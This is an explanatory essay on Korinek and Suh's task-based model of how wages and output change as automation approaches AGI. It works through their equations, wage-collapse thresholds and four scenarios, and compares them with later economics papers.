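# Korinek and Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI": a model of wages and output

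## What the paper asks and how it represents work

In the working paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines can do more and more human work. The end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform. They ask how output and wages change along the way, and in particular whether wages rise or collapse.

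In the model, if the hardest human task has a finite difficulty and machines reach that level, wages collapse, meaning that a worker ends up earning no more than a unit of machinery does. If machines can never do some tasks, wages can keep rising forever, provided automation is slow enough for investment to keep pace. Fast automation can also push wages down well before machines can do every task.

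Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia who began his career studying financial crises and turned to AI in 2015. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper's title page lists his and Suh's affiliations at the time as the University of Virginia, Brookings and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI).

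Before the March 2024 version of the paper, Korinek (2023) presented three of its scenarios to a wider public in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They were business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five. The two timelines came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had conjectured in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek gave each scenario more than a 10 percent chance and advised governments to test their policies against all three. The article's charts of output and wages came from a 2023 version of the working paper. The March 2024 version has a fourth scenario, in which a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks.

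"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" circulates as a preprint and in two working-paper series, and the abstracts differ in only one clause. In the abstracts of the preprint and the Centre for Economic Policy Research version, wages may rise forever if the distribution of task complexity has a "sufficiently thick infinite tail". In the National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, they may do so if automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly". The second wording is easier to follow and slightly more exact, because a thick tail doesn't guarantee that wages keep rising if automation advances through it quickly enough.

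### Tasks, workers and machines

Simple growth models treat output as produced directly from labor and capital. In task-based models, labor and capital perform tasks, which combine to produce output. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) is an early example, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In the version Korinek and Suh adopt, people can do every task, but machines can do only those that technology allows. Automation means adding a task to the set that machines can do.

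Korinek and Suh add an order to the list of tasks, ranking them by complexity, meaning how hard each is for a machine. In their model, automation proceeds from the least complex tasks to the most complex. They focus mainly on the final stage, when few or no tasks remain that only humans can do, which earlier authors had mostly not studied.

Capital (K) is everything productive that people can make more of, such as factories, robots and computer chips. Labor (L) is human work, and its quantity is fixed at 1. In each period, a unit of labor earns the wage (w) and a unit of capital earns the return on capital (R), which is like the rent on a machine. Markets are competitive, so a unit of either earns what one more unit would add to output. Capital or labor therefore earns a lot when it is scarce where the economy needs it. Korinek and Suh choose their units so that a unit of capital does exactly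 as much of an automated task as a unit of labor does, so w and R can be compared directly.

All the tasks together make total output, Y:

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount done of the task with complexity i, and Φ(i) is the fraction of tasks with complexity i or less. A is productivity, the output from one unit of every task. The integral is a kind of average over tasks, and its form depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is high, plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Korinek and Suh generally assume that σ is below 1, so extra work on one task mostly doesn't compensate for too little of another.

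In an office that produces reports, half the work might be drafting and half checking. With A set to 1 and σ to 0.5, the value in the paper's simulations, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/drafting + 0.5/checking). One unit of each gives an output of 1. If a machine raises drafting to 10 units while checking stays at 1, output rises to only 1.82, and even infinite drafting would raise it only to 2. Unchecked drafts pile up, so anyone who can check them is very valuable. Doubling checking while drafting stays at 10 raises output from 1.82 to 3.33. At σ = 0.2, a value from another of the paper's illustrations, infinite drafting would raise output by just 19 percent. If the two tasks were perfect substitutes, ten units of drafting and one of checking would give 5.5.

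Who does each task depends on one number, the automation index I:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i is below I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) otherwise

where k(i) and ℓ(i) are the capital and labor that firms assign to the task. Below the index, a machine can replace a worker one for one. At or above it, machines are useless. There is no middle ground in which software makes a person somewhat faster at a task that still needs a person, unless one cuts the task into smaller pieces and hands some of them to the machine. That is roughly what the authors have in mind, as their very small tasks show.

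### How far the machines have to go

The index grows exponentially, I = I₀e^(gt), where I₀ is its starting level, t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Korinek and Suh base this on Moore's law, the regularity that the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years. They also point to the compute (computational resources) that developers use to train leading AI systems, which had been doubling roughly every six months. Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies the starting level by 32, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million.

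What a rising index does to work depends on how many tasks lie ahead of it. For the unbounded case, in which there is no hardest task, the authors use a Pareto distribution:

Φ(i) = 1 − e^(−λ log i)

The parameter λ sets how quickly the tail thins out, and a small λ means a thick tail. With the growing index in this formula, the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a rate of λg a year. At λg = 0.01, the paper's figure for business as usual, 1 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year. The remainder halves about every 69 years and never reaches zero. Only the product of λ and g matters here, so the condition in the abstract is better described as one about speed.

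In the bounded case there is a most complex task, at I_max, and the authors set

Φ(i) = 1 − (1 − log i / log I_max)^β, with β = 1

so that machines take over the same number of percentage points of all tasks every year until, after T years, nothing remains. A constant slice of the whole is a growing fraction of what is left, and it uses up the remainder on a known date.

Korinek describes the brain as a computational entity that turns sensory data into actions and thoughts, with even creativity and intuition being products of neural circuits. Biology limits how much the brain can compute, so there should be a bound on the complexity of the tasks it can perform. Korinek wrote in 2023 that the most advanced AI models were already close to the brain in computational complexity by many measures.

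He supports the unbounded view by extrapolating from economic history. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have automated simple mechanical and mental work and moved on to harder work. But this record would look the same under either distribution as long as machines were far from any upper limit. It shows that harder work remained for people to do, but little about how much. The brain argument seems the stronger of the two, though it doesn't establish when machines would reach a finite limit, which may still be a long way off.

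The unbounded tail also has an interpretation that doesn't require infinitely hard tasks. Korinek and Suh note that a society may keep some work human, such as part of what priests, judges and lawmakers do, even when machines could do it. On this interpretation, the answer to the question about wages depends partly on law and custom, and whether the brain is finite doesn't matter.

### Do new jobs bring new tasks?

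Korinek and Suh assume a fixed stock of "atomistic" tasks, so Φ does not change over time in the model. Many labor economists would object to this assumption. Acemoglu and Restrepo, and David Autor after them, have stressed that innovation creates tasks as well as destroying them. If new work for people keeps appearing, a model in which automation only removes work will be too pessimistic.

Korinek and Suh divide work into smaller units than O*NET, an American database of occupations. O*NET lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" among the main tasks of economists. Korinek and Suh treat this as a bundle of many smaller tasks, such as recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding students' questions, reading their faces, and keeping track of the plan. At this level, they argue, innovation only recombines what already exists. Their example is prompt engineering, the craft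 of writing instructions for AI systems. It was a new job, but people could do all of its parts long before generative AI existed: defining a desired output, writing a first prompt, entering it, reading the result, judging it, deciding whether to try again, and sharing the outcome.

This reply works well against the claim that new jobs will rescue wages after full automation. Machines that can perform every elementary task can also perform any new combination of them, including jobs nobody has thought of yet. The reply works less well for the years before full automation, because Φ describes how much weight each level of complexity has in production, as well as which levels exist. New jobs that involve a lot of judging and deciding, for example, would shift weight toward tasks that machines cannot yet do, and so support demand for labor without adding any new elementary tasks. The model excludes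 such a shift only because it holds Φ fixed. The objection about new jobs is therefore weak once automation is complete but still has considerable force during the transition, when most of the wage changes that people would live through take place.

### Is compute the right yardstick?

Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the number of elementary calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a machine needs to perform it. This measure usefully separates what is hard for machines from what feels hard to people. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation but may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground requires a great deal of computation, even though it feels effortless.

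The paper's definition concerns the compute needed to carry out a task, but its growth chart shows the compute used to train AI systems, which is a different quantity. Training compute has also become a poor guide to what a system can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text. He explains that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so total training compute tracks them much less well than loss does, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*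 (2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and synthetic data use so much of it.

Korinek and Suh mention better algorithms as a further source of progress and say that their results hold beyond the compute interpretation. The equations allow this because complexity affects output only through Φ(I), the share of tasks that machines can do, and a task's own difficulty has no effect on how much it contributes. If a new algorithm cuts the compute that every task needs by the same factor, the effect is the same as multiplying the index I by that factor. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. If compute also doubles every six months, the effective index grows, very roughly, 24-fold a year instead of fourfold.

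The paper's numbers don't depend on compute either. For the business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh choose λg directly. A λg of 0.01 fits Moore's law if λ is about 0.03 and the six-month doubling if λ is about 0.007, and they don't say which they mean. In the bounded case, g cancels out once the starting share of automated tasks and the number of years T are fixed, and T comes from Hinton's conjecture. The model needs an index that rises, and growth in compute is one possible explanation for the rise.

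The model also needs the ranking of tasks to stay fixed, and algorithmic progress could change it. An advance that makes programming much easier for machines but leaves plumbing as hard as before reorders the tasks as well as moving the frontier. A single Φ with a single threshold moving through it then no longer describes automation. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards, has already upset one such ordering. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3.

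## How automation changes wages when the capital stock is fixed

Automation attracts investment, which raises wages. To isolate the effect of automation, Korinek and Suh first hold the capital stock K constant and let only the automated share of tasks, Φ, rise. Wages then rise before falling, and they stop falling before machines can do every task.

### When labor stops being scarce

Suppose that machines do all the automated tasks and people do all the others. Every task counts equally in production, so firms spread each resource evenly. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human-only task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Tasks are complements, which makes an extra unit most valuable where tasks get the least. A worker therefore earns more than a unit of capital as long as

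K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ), or equivalently K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

In the labor-scarce region, which Korinek and Suh identify with the past 200 years, a rise in Φ, the share of tasks that are automated, spreads the same capital over more tasks and concentrates the same workers in fewer. Capital per automated task and labor per remaining task become equal at Φ = K/(K + L).

Beyond that point, keeping everyone in human-only tasks would give those tasks more labor than the automated ones have capital. Firms do better by putting some people back on automated work, until every task gets the same amount, K + L. Output is then

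Y = A(K + L)

and one more unit of either labor or capital adds A. The wage and the return on capital both equal A, and workers and machines are interchangeable at the margin. This is the labor-abundant region.

Wages collapse when the share of tasks that are automated reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. This share is always below 1, so the collapse comes before machines can do everything. With equal amounts of capital and labor, it happens when half of all tasks are automated, and with ten units of capital per worker, at 91 percent. The tasks that only humans can do are still indispensable, but they pay no premium, because any worker in the model can do them and there are now more workers than these tasks need. Automating more tasks after this point doesn't raise output either, because capital adds no more to output in a newly automated task than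 in an old one.

The threshold doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution σ, because σ determines how much output is lost when tasks are out of balance, and at the threshold they are in balance. Strong complementarity between tasks (a low σ) can make wages much higher before the threshold, but it can't delay the collapse in wages.

### Why wages rise and then fall

In the labor-scarce region, with L = 1, the wage is

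w = A^((σ−1)/σ) [Y(1 − Φ)]^(1/σ)

The wage rises whenever Y(1 − Φ) rises, where Y is output and 1 − Φ is the share of tasks that only humans can do. Automation raises Y because plentiful capital takes over work that scarce labor was doing (the productivity effect), but it lowers 1 − Φ, so displaced workers have to crowd into the remaining tasks (the displacement effect).

The productivity effect shrinks as automation advances. The fixed capital stock is spread over more tasks and workers are concentrated in fewer, so replacing labor with capital in one more task raises output less. The displacement effect grows, because each percentage point of tasks automated is a larger share of the tasks people still do. It is one-seventieth of them when people do 70 percent of all tasks, and one-fifth when they do 5 percent.

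For their simulations Korinek and Suh set A = 0.5, σ = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1. Output and the wage are then

Y = 0.5 / [Φ²/4.6 + (1 − Φ)²] and w = 2[Y(1 − Φ)]²

which give these values:

| Automated share Φ | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.58 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 0.608 (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
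| 0.75 | 2.71 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 0.82 and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

At Φ = 0.30, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises output by 2.5 percent and cuts the human-only share by 1.4 percent, so the wage rises. At the starting point of Φ = 0.608, the same step raises output by 2.2 percent and cuts the human-only share by 2.6 percent, so the wage falls by about 0.8 percent.

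The calibrated economy thus starts just past the point where wages peak. With A constant, wages can rise from there only if capital grows. If capital stays fixed, wages eventually fall by 64 percent, while output rises by 31 percent and the return on a unit of capital triples.

At σ = 0.5, wages peak when the human-only share is 1/√(1 + K), or 42 percent here, and stop falling when it reaches 1/(1 + K), or 18 percent. The starting point is close enough to the peak that a modest change in the inputs would move it to the other side. With 5.5 units of capital instead of 4.6, wages would peak with exactly 60.8 percent of tasks automated.

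In a more extreme example, K = 10 and σ = 0.2. Wages climb to almost seven times A by the time machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before the automated share reaches 91 percent. The fall is steep because wages had climbed so high. With so much capital and such strong complementarity, the last tasks that only people can do are extremely valuable until there are enough people to do them. Total output grows elevenfold between no automation and the threshold.

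A factor price frontier shows every combination of wage and return on capital that is possible at a given level of automation. More capital per worker means a higher wage and a lower return. At the calibrated starting point, the wage could be anywhere from 0.50, with little capital, to almost 3.25, with a practically unlimited amount. At Φ = 0.75, the upper limit is 8. Automation therefore keeps raising the wage that workers could earn if capital were abundant enough, until the last task is automated. When machines can do every task, the frontier shrinks to a single point at which a worker and a unit of capital both earn A.

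### How bad is the collapse?

A fall from 1.40 to 0.50 seems hard to reconcile with a later paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which proves that workers' total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. The proof uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone", where a small, representative group of workers produces everything the way people did before AGI. Because output scales in proportion to its inputs, these workers would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so moving them there can't increase total output, which means current wages can't be lower than the old ones.

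The difference comes from the starting points. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no compute, so labor alone produces everything. The equivalent in Korinek and Suh's model is a worker without capital, who earns 0.50. The wage after the collapse is also 0.50, so the result holds as an equality. The wage of 1.40 comes from an economy in which machines already do 61 percent of tasks and make the workers on the other 39 percent much more valuable.

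Workers leaving this economy would each have to take 4.6 units of capital to carry on as before. A worker with that much capital would produce 2.14. If both stay in the automated economy, the worker earns 0.50 and the capital earns 2.30, or 2.80 together. So the argument does show that people don't become poorer overall, provided they own the capital. A worker who owns no capital loses almost two thirds of their income.

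The final wage also has the same basis in both models. In Restrepo's model, once AI does a worker's most compute-intensive task, the worker earns the value of the compute needed to replicate that work. Because Korinek and Suh's units make one unit of capital equal to one unit of labor, this value is A in their model. Restrepo also finds that a group's wage can drop suddenly during the transition. This happens if compute is already plentiful, a lack of new algorithms is holding back automation, and AI becomes able to do the last task that only that group could do.

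His guarantee applies only to the total, so particular groups could still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He notes that the argument fails if people in the no-AGI zone must compete with the AGI economy for another finite resource, such as land.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Workers might fare better because of comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specializing and trading. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people might keep good jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task, because compute would always be limited and would go to its most valuable uses. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 doing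 electrical engineering, it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, replied that comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade, but not how much each will gain in the future. The terms of trade, or what people get in exchange for their work, can worsen. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans at some things, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

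Smith's numbers illustrate the point. Suppose one AI appointment is as good as five human ones. Nobody will then pay a human doctor more for an appointment than a fifth of what the compute for an AI appointment costs. When that compute costs $2,000, the ceiling is $400, which has no effect because a human appointment is worth only $200. If compute becomes so plentiful that the same amount rents for $100, the ceiling falls to $20. The human doctor may still have a job and a comparative advantage, but would earn little.

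Smith argues that the richer AI makes society, the more people will want from AI, so the opportunity cost of compute (what it could earn in its best alternative use) will keep rising however much compute there is. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, once labor is abundant, a unit of capital earns the same return, A, whether there are five units per worker or five thousand, because demand and supply grow together. The price of compute also settles at a constant in Restrepo's model. Opportunity cost can rise without limit only if something keeps the supply of compute behind demand.

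Smith made that condition explicit when he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. He claims only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible, and his reason depends on constraints that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on the land and energy that data centers can use. He thinks compute may stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He also accepts that horses lost out when the urban land and human care they needed became more profitable in other uses. People could lose out in the same way if the energy they need becomes more profitable in other uses.

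The remaining dispute is mostly about whether AI capital can multiply freely. If it can, comparative advantage keeps people employed, as they also are in Korinek and Suh's model, but it doesn't keep their pay high.

### Which side of the peak is the economy on?

Korinek and Suh chose the starting values of Φ and K to produce a labor share of 66 percent with capital at its steady state. Those values happen to fall just past the peak, but Korinek and Suh didn't estimate where the real economy is on the curve.

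Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, did try to estimate it and reach the opposite answer. They prove that, in a competitive economy where output scales in proportion to its inputs, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage. They then fit a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to data on output, hours, capital, productivity and labor shares. The American data run from 1954 to 2019, and the data for Japan and ten European countries start in 1995.

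The labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the average wage. Autor and Kausik attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth over the period to the falling labor share. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, by contrast, wages peak at a labor share of 71 percent, and the economy starts below that, at 66 percent.

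The size of Autor and Kausik's estimate is questionable, and its sign may be too. Their formula for the wage effect depends heavily on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit used to measure capital. They use dollars or euros. With the same elasticity, measuring capital in thousands of dollars would turn the American gain into a loss. Korinek and Suh avoid this problem by measuring capital in worker-equivalents. Using their capital-labor ratio of 4.6 and labor share of 66 percent in Autor and Kausik's formula, with the American elasticity, shrinks the gain from 2.4 percent to about 0.03 percent.

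The elasticity itself is more informative. Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together, although the second figure is imprecise. Korinek and Suh assume 0.5. The two quantities aren't quite the same, since Autor and Kausik estimate substitution between capital and labor as a whole, while Korinek and Suh model substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.92 in the model, with K = 4.6 and a labor share of 66 percent, the economy starts at Φ ≈ 0.38 and wages peak at Φ = 0.46. Wages are therefore still rising at the start, but they can gain only about 2 percent more, and they still collapse at Φ = 0.82.

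The starting point is therefore near the top of the curve with either elasticity, and which side it is on depends on assumptions that neither paper establishes. Past data also provide little evidence about large changes. According to the official figures that Autor and Kausik cite, the American labor share fell only from about 68 to 58 percent between 1987 and 2019, and a relationship that holds over that range may not hold when machines take over much more of the work.

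A newer model implies a worse outcome for wages when capital is fixed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy to 2030. In its "substantial" scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the work that people did before, and three quarters of that use replaces workers instead of assisting them. The paper's approximate formula implies that the average wage would be roughly 8 percent lower than without AI if the capital stock didn't respond to AI at all.

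In that scenario, AI raises the average wage only if the capital stock grows by at least about 1.3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what capital earns. If the stock grows by 1 percent for each such increase, the average wage in 2030 is 1.6 percent lower than it would have been without AI. If it grows by 3 percent, the wage is 2.1 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues consider the 3 percent case more likely because investors can finance and build computing capacity quickly.

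## Automation against capital accumulation, and the four simulated scenarios

Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages people to save and invest. The larger capital stock then pushes wages back up. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how quickly machines take over tasks compared with how quickly people build more machines.

### How saving raises wages

If nobody invests, automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks, which raises the annual return on a unit of capital from 0.16 at the starting point to 0.39 when machines can do 75 percent of tasks.

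In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the work, owns all the capital, and divides output between consumption and investment. It chooses a path on which its consumption grows each year by

(R − ρ − δ) / η

where R is the return on a unit of capital, ρ is the household's impatience, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η measures how strongly the household prefers steady consumption. At a return of 0.16 consumption grows by 1 percent a year, and at 0.39 by 12.5 percent. To get that faster growth, the household has to invest more of its income.

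| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.04 | Discount rate (impatience) |
| η | 2 | Preference for steady consumption |
| δ | 0.1 | Depreciation |
| σ | 0.5 | Elasticity of substitution between tasks |
| A | 0.5 | Productivity |
| L | 1 | Labor |
| Φ₀ | 0.608 | Automated share at the start |
| K₀ | 4.6 | Capital at the start |

More capital raises wages because automated tasks and human tasks are complements. At the starting point, 1 percent more capital raises the wage by about 0.7 percent, so a little over 1 percent more capital offsets the 0.8 percent wage loss from automating another percentage point of tasks. If machines could do 75 percent of tasks and the capital stock hadn't changed, offsetting the wage loss from the next percentage point would take about 5 percent more capital.

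### Upper and lower limits on wages

Korinek and Suh argue that wages must lie between two paths, whatever the distribution of task complexity. On the lower path, capital never grows. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly whenever automation advances, which keeps its return at ρ + δ, or 0.14, the level at which the household no longer wants to add to it. With the calibrated values, the paper's formulas give these limits:

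| Automated share | Wage with fixed capital | Wage with instantly adjusting capital | Capital needed for the higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.91 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unlimited |

As automation advances, wages depend more and more on how much people have saved. Once machines can do every task, the wage suddenly becomes A, however much people have saved. The very high wages possible just before that point are only a theoretical ceiling, because reaching them would take almost 2,000 times the initial capital stock.

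The lower limit is less general than the paper claims. The proof relies on higher returns making people save more, but people who expect to be much richer soon also have a reason to save less now. A household with a strong enough preference for steady consumption would run down its capital before full automation, and wages would then drop below the fixed-capital path. In the paper's simulation of AGI in 20 years, the household instead accumulates capital rapidly in advance. The wage at full automation is the same in either case.

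### How fast can automation go before wages collapse?

If task complexity has no upper limit, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital growth. In the long run, capital can grow by at most (A − ρ − δ)/η, which is 18 percent a year with the paper's numbers. Korinek and Suh compare this with λg, the percentage of the remaining tasks automated each year.

At automation rates up to 9 percent a year, capital accumulates fast enough to keep up, and the pace of automation limits growth. Wages grow at λg/(1 − σ), which is twice the rate of automation. They rise 2 percent a year when machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually, and 10 percent when machines take over 5 percent. Faster automation helps workers in this range because capital is plentiful and each newly automated task adds a productive use for it. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent, when the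 automation rate is 9 percent.

At automation rates between 9 and 18 percent a year, capital accumulation can't keep up with automation. Wages still grow, at (18 percent − λg)/σ, but faster automation now slows that growth. Wages grow by 12 percent a year when the automation rate is 12 percent, and by 6 percent when it is 15. Above 18 percent, human-only tasks disappear faster than capital grows. Labor eventually stops being scarce, and the wage falls to 0.50 and stays there.

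The elasticity of substitution, σ, affects only the lower threshold, which is 1 − σ times the growth rate of capital. If σ were 0.72 instead of 0.5, wage growth would peak at an automation rate of about 5 percent, but the threshold for wage collapse would remain 18 percent.

In the March 2024 text, the proposition for the middle range wrongly has the labor share converging to one. The correct limit is zero, as the algebra in the appendix shows. At an automation rate of 12 percent, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent, so workers keep getting richer even as nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

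The proposition also assumes a constant savings rate, which works out to 56 percent of output. That rate suits an economy close to full automation but is too high when automation is slow. At an automation rate of 1 percent, saving that much would push the return on capital down to about 9 percent, less than the 10 percent of capital that wears out each year. If the household chooses its savings rate instead, both thresholds and all the growth rates stay the same, but the long-run labor share at this slow pace is 40 percent, not the 57 percent that the paper's formula gives.

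### Does more capital always help?

Two papers from 2026 weaken the conclusion that wages keep rising as long as capital accumulation outpaces automation. One changes the assumption about who saves, and the other about what determines automation.

Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns everything, so shifting income from wages to capital doesn't change who receives it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) instead assume that workers, owners of ordinary capital, and owners of "artificial labor" (AI systems that do human work) save different fractions of their incomes. Automation can then lower wages and so reduce the workers' savings that help fund it. It becomes self-financing, which they call breakaway, once savings from the other two kinds of income cover all the investment it needs. Breakaway doesn't guarantee good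 wages, because the artificial labor whose income helps fund automation may also compete with workers.

Edhan and Hellman find that total labor income falls toward zero if, over time, the loss of human tasks outweighs the combined effect of AI that makes people more productive and growth in other inputs. Human and artificial labor are substitutes in their model, so accumulating machines helps workers less. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labor is 2, AI doesn't make people more productive, and both kinds of machine grow by 18 percent a year. Labor income then shrinks if automation takes more than 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, which is half of Korinek and Suh's upper threshold.

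*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) raises a more basic problem with Korinek and Suh's model, in which machines cannot do tasks above the automation index, however cheap they become. It assumes instead that machines can do any task, but do it badly until they have enough data about it. Production generates this data, so workers help train the machines that replace them. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker.

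In Farboodi and colleagues' model, when capital is fixed and tasks are complements, the share of tasks left to people falls toward zero, but ever more slowly. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, because displacement cancels the gains from better machines. By Korinek and Suh's reasoning, such slow automation should be good for wages. When Farboodi and colleagues add capital accumulation, output becomes infinite in finite time, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

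In this model, cheaper or better machines can take over more tasks instead of only making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh's hopeful result for unbounded tasks therefore requires both slow automation and tasks that, for technical, legal, or cultural reasons, machines can't take over simply by becoming cheap.

### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths from the same starting point. They assign no probabilities to them, and the results are scenarios, not forecasts.

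| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise almost in step |
| AGI in 20 years | About 2 percentage points of all tasks each year | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18 percent |
| AGI in 5 years | About 8 percentage points of all tasks each year | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
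| Burst of automation | A mixture of fast automation and a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Growth in the business-as-usual scenario resembles that of advanced economies over the past century because Korinek and Suh chose a rate of automation that produces such growth. The match makes the scenario a sensible starting point for comparisons, but it isn't evidence for the model. Productivity A stays constant, so automation and the investment it attracts account for all the growth.

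In the AGI scenarios, machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks per year when full automation is 20 years away, 10 percent when it is 10 years away, and 50 percent when it is two years away. Automation therefore speeds up until capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep pace.

Investment can still delay the collapse in wages when automation is slow enough. In the 20-year scenario, if capital never grew, wages would hit bottom after about 11 years, when machines could do 82 percent of tasks. If capital had tripled by then, wages would not hit bottom until machines could do 93 percent, between years 16 and 17. In the five-year scenario, the collapse would come after 2.7 years with fixed capital and comes after about 3 years in the simulation, so investment hardly delays it.

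In the burst scenario, wages recover because the automation frontier slows down while capital keeps growing. If 5 percent of tasks remained for people, labor would become scarce again once there were more than 19 units of capital per worker. Wages can then rise quickly. With σ at 0.5 and a fixed set of human-only tasks, a 10 percent rise in output raises the wage by 21 percent. In the long run, workers benefit from the same slow automation as under business as usual, but they first go through several years in which their work earns no more than a machine's. The model's household also has income from capital during those years.

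### Where the 18 percent growth comes from

After full automation, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year without labor. The household invests 56 percent of that output, which adds 28 percent to the capital stock each year. Since 10 percent of the stock wears out each year, capital grows by 18 percent a year. Output grows at the same rate, doubling about every four years, while the wage stays at 0.50.

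This figure depends heavily on productivity, A, because A determines how quickly machines can produce more machines in this model. In other growth models, its value is often just a choice of units. With A at 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent, and at 0.14 or less it would stop.

Korinek and Suh call their value of A standard, but other values match the 66 percent labor share equally well when combined with a different initial automated share and capital stock. If machines could do half of all tasks at the start, an A of about 0.34 and a capital stock of 1.9 would give the same labor share and initial return on capital, but growth after AGI would be 10 percent. If machines could already do 70 percent of tasks, growth would be 26 percent. Nobody has measured the share of "atomistic" tasks that machines can do, so the 18 percent growth rate is best read as an illustration of very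 fast growth.

It also requires capital that people can reproduce without limit. The thousandth data center must be as productive as the first, and there must be enough land, energy, and minerals to build it. If any of these becomes scarce, the return on capital falls as more is built, and economic growth slows.

Before full automation, the supply of capital matters even more in the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues than in their "substantial" one. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI performs 30 percent of the work that people did before, and American output is growing by 15.4 percent a year. The average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI if enough capital were added to keep its return from rising, but 9 percent lower if the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in its return.

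Korinek and colleagues' main estimate, a wage gain of 9.7 percent, may be optimistic. It comes with a return on capital of 8.3 percent a year after depreciation. Under the 2024 paper's assumptions about the household, people would accept consumption growth of 15.4 percent only if that return were about 35 percent; at lower returns, they would rather consume more now and invest less. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet connect the return on capital to growth in this way, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. In their model, a higher return leaves less of AI's gains for wages.

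### The dates and the economy since 2024

Hinton's forecast of 5 to 20 years, counted from May 2023, puts AGI between 2028 and 2043. Korinek also quotes Hinton's caveat that he made the forecast "without much confidence". In early 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI in about five years, close to the early end of Hinton's range.

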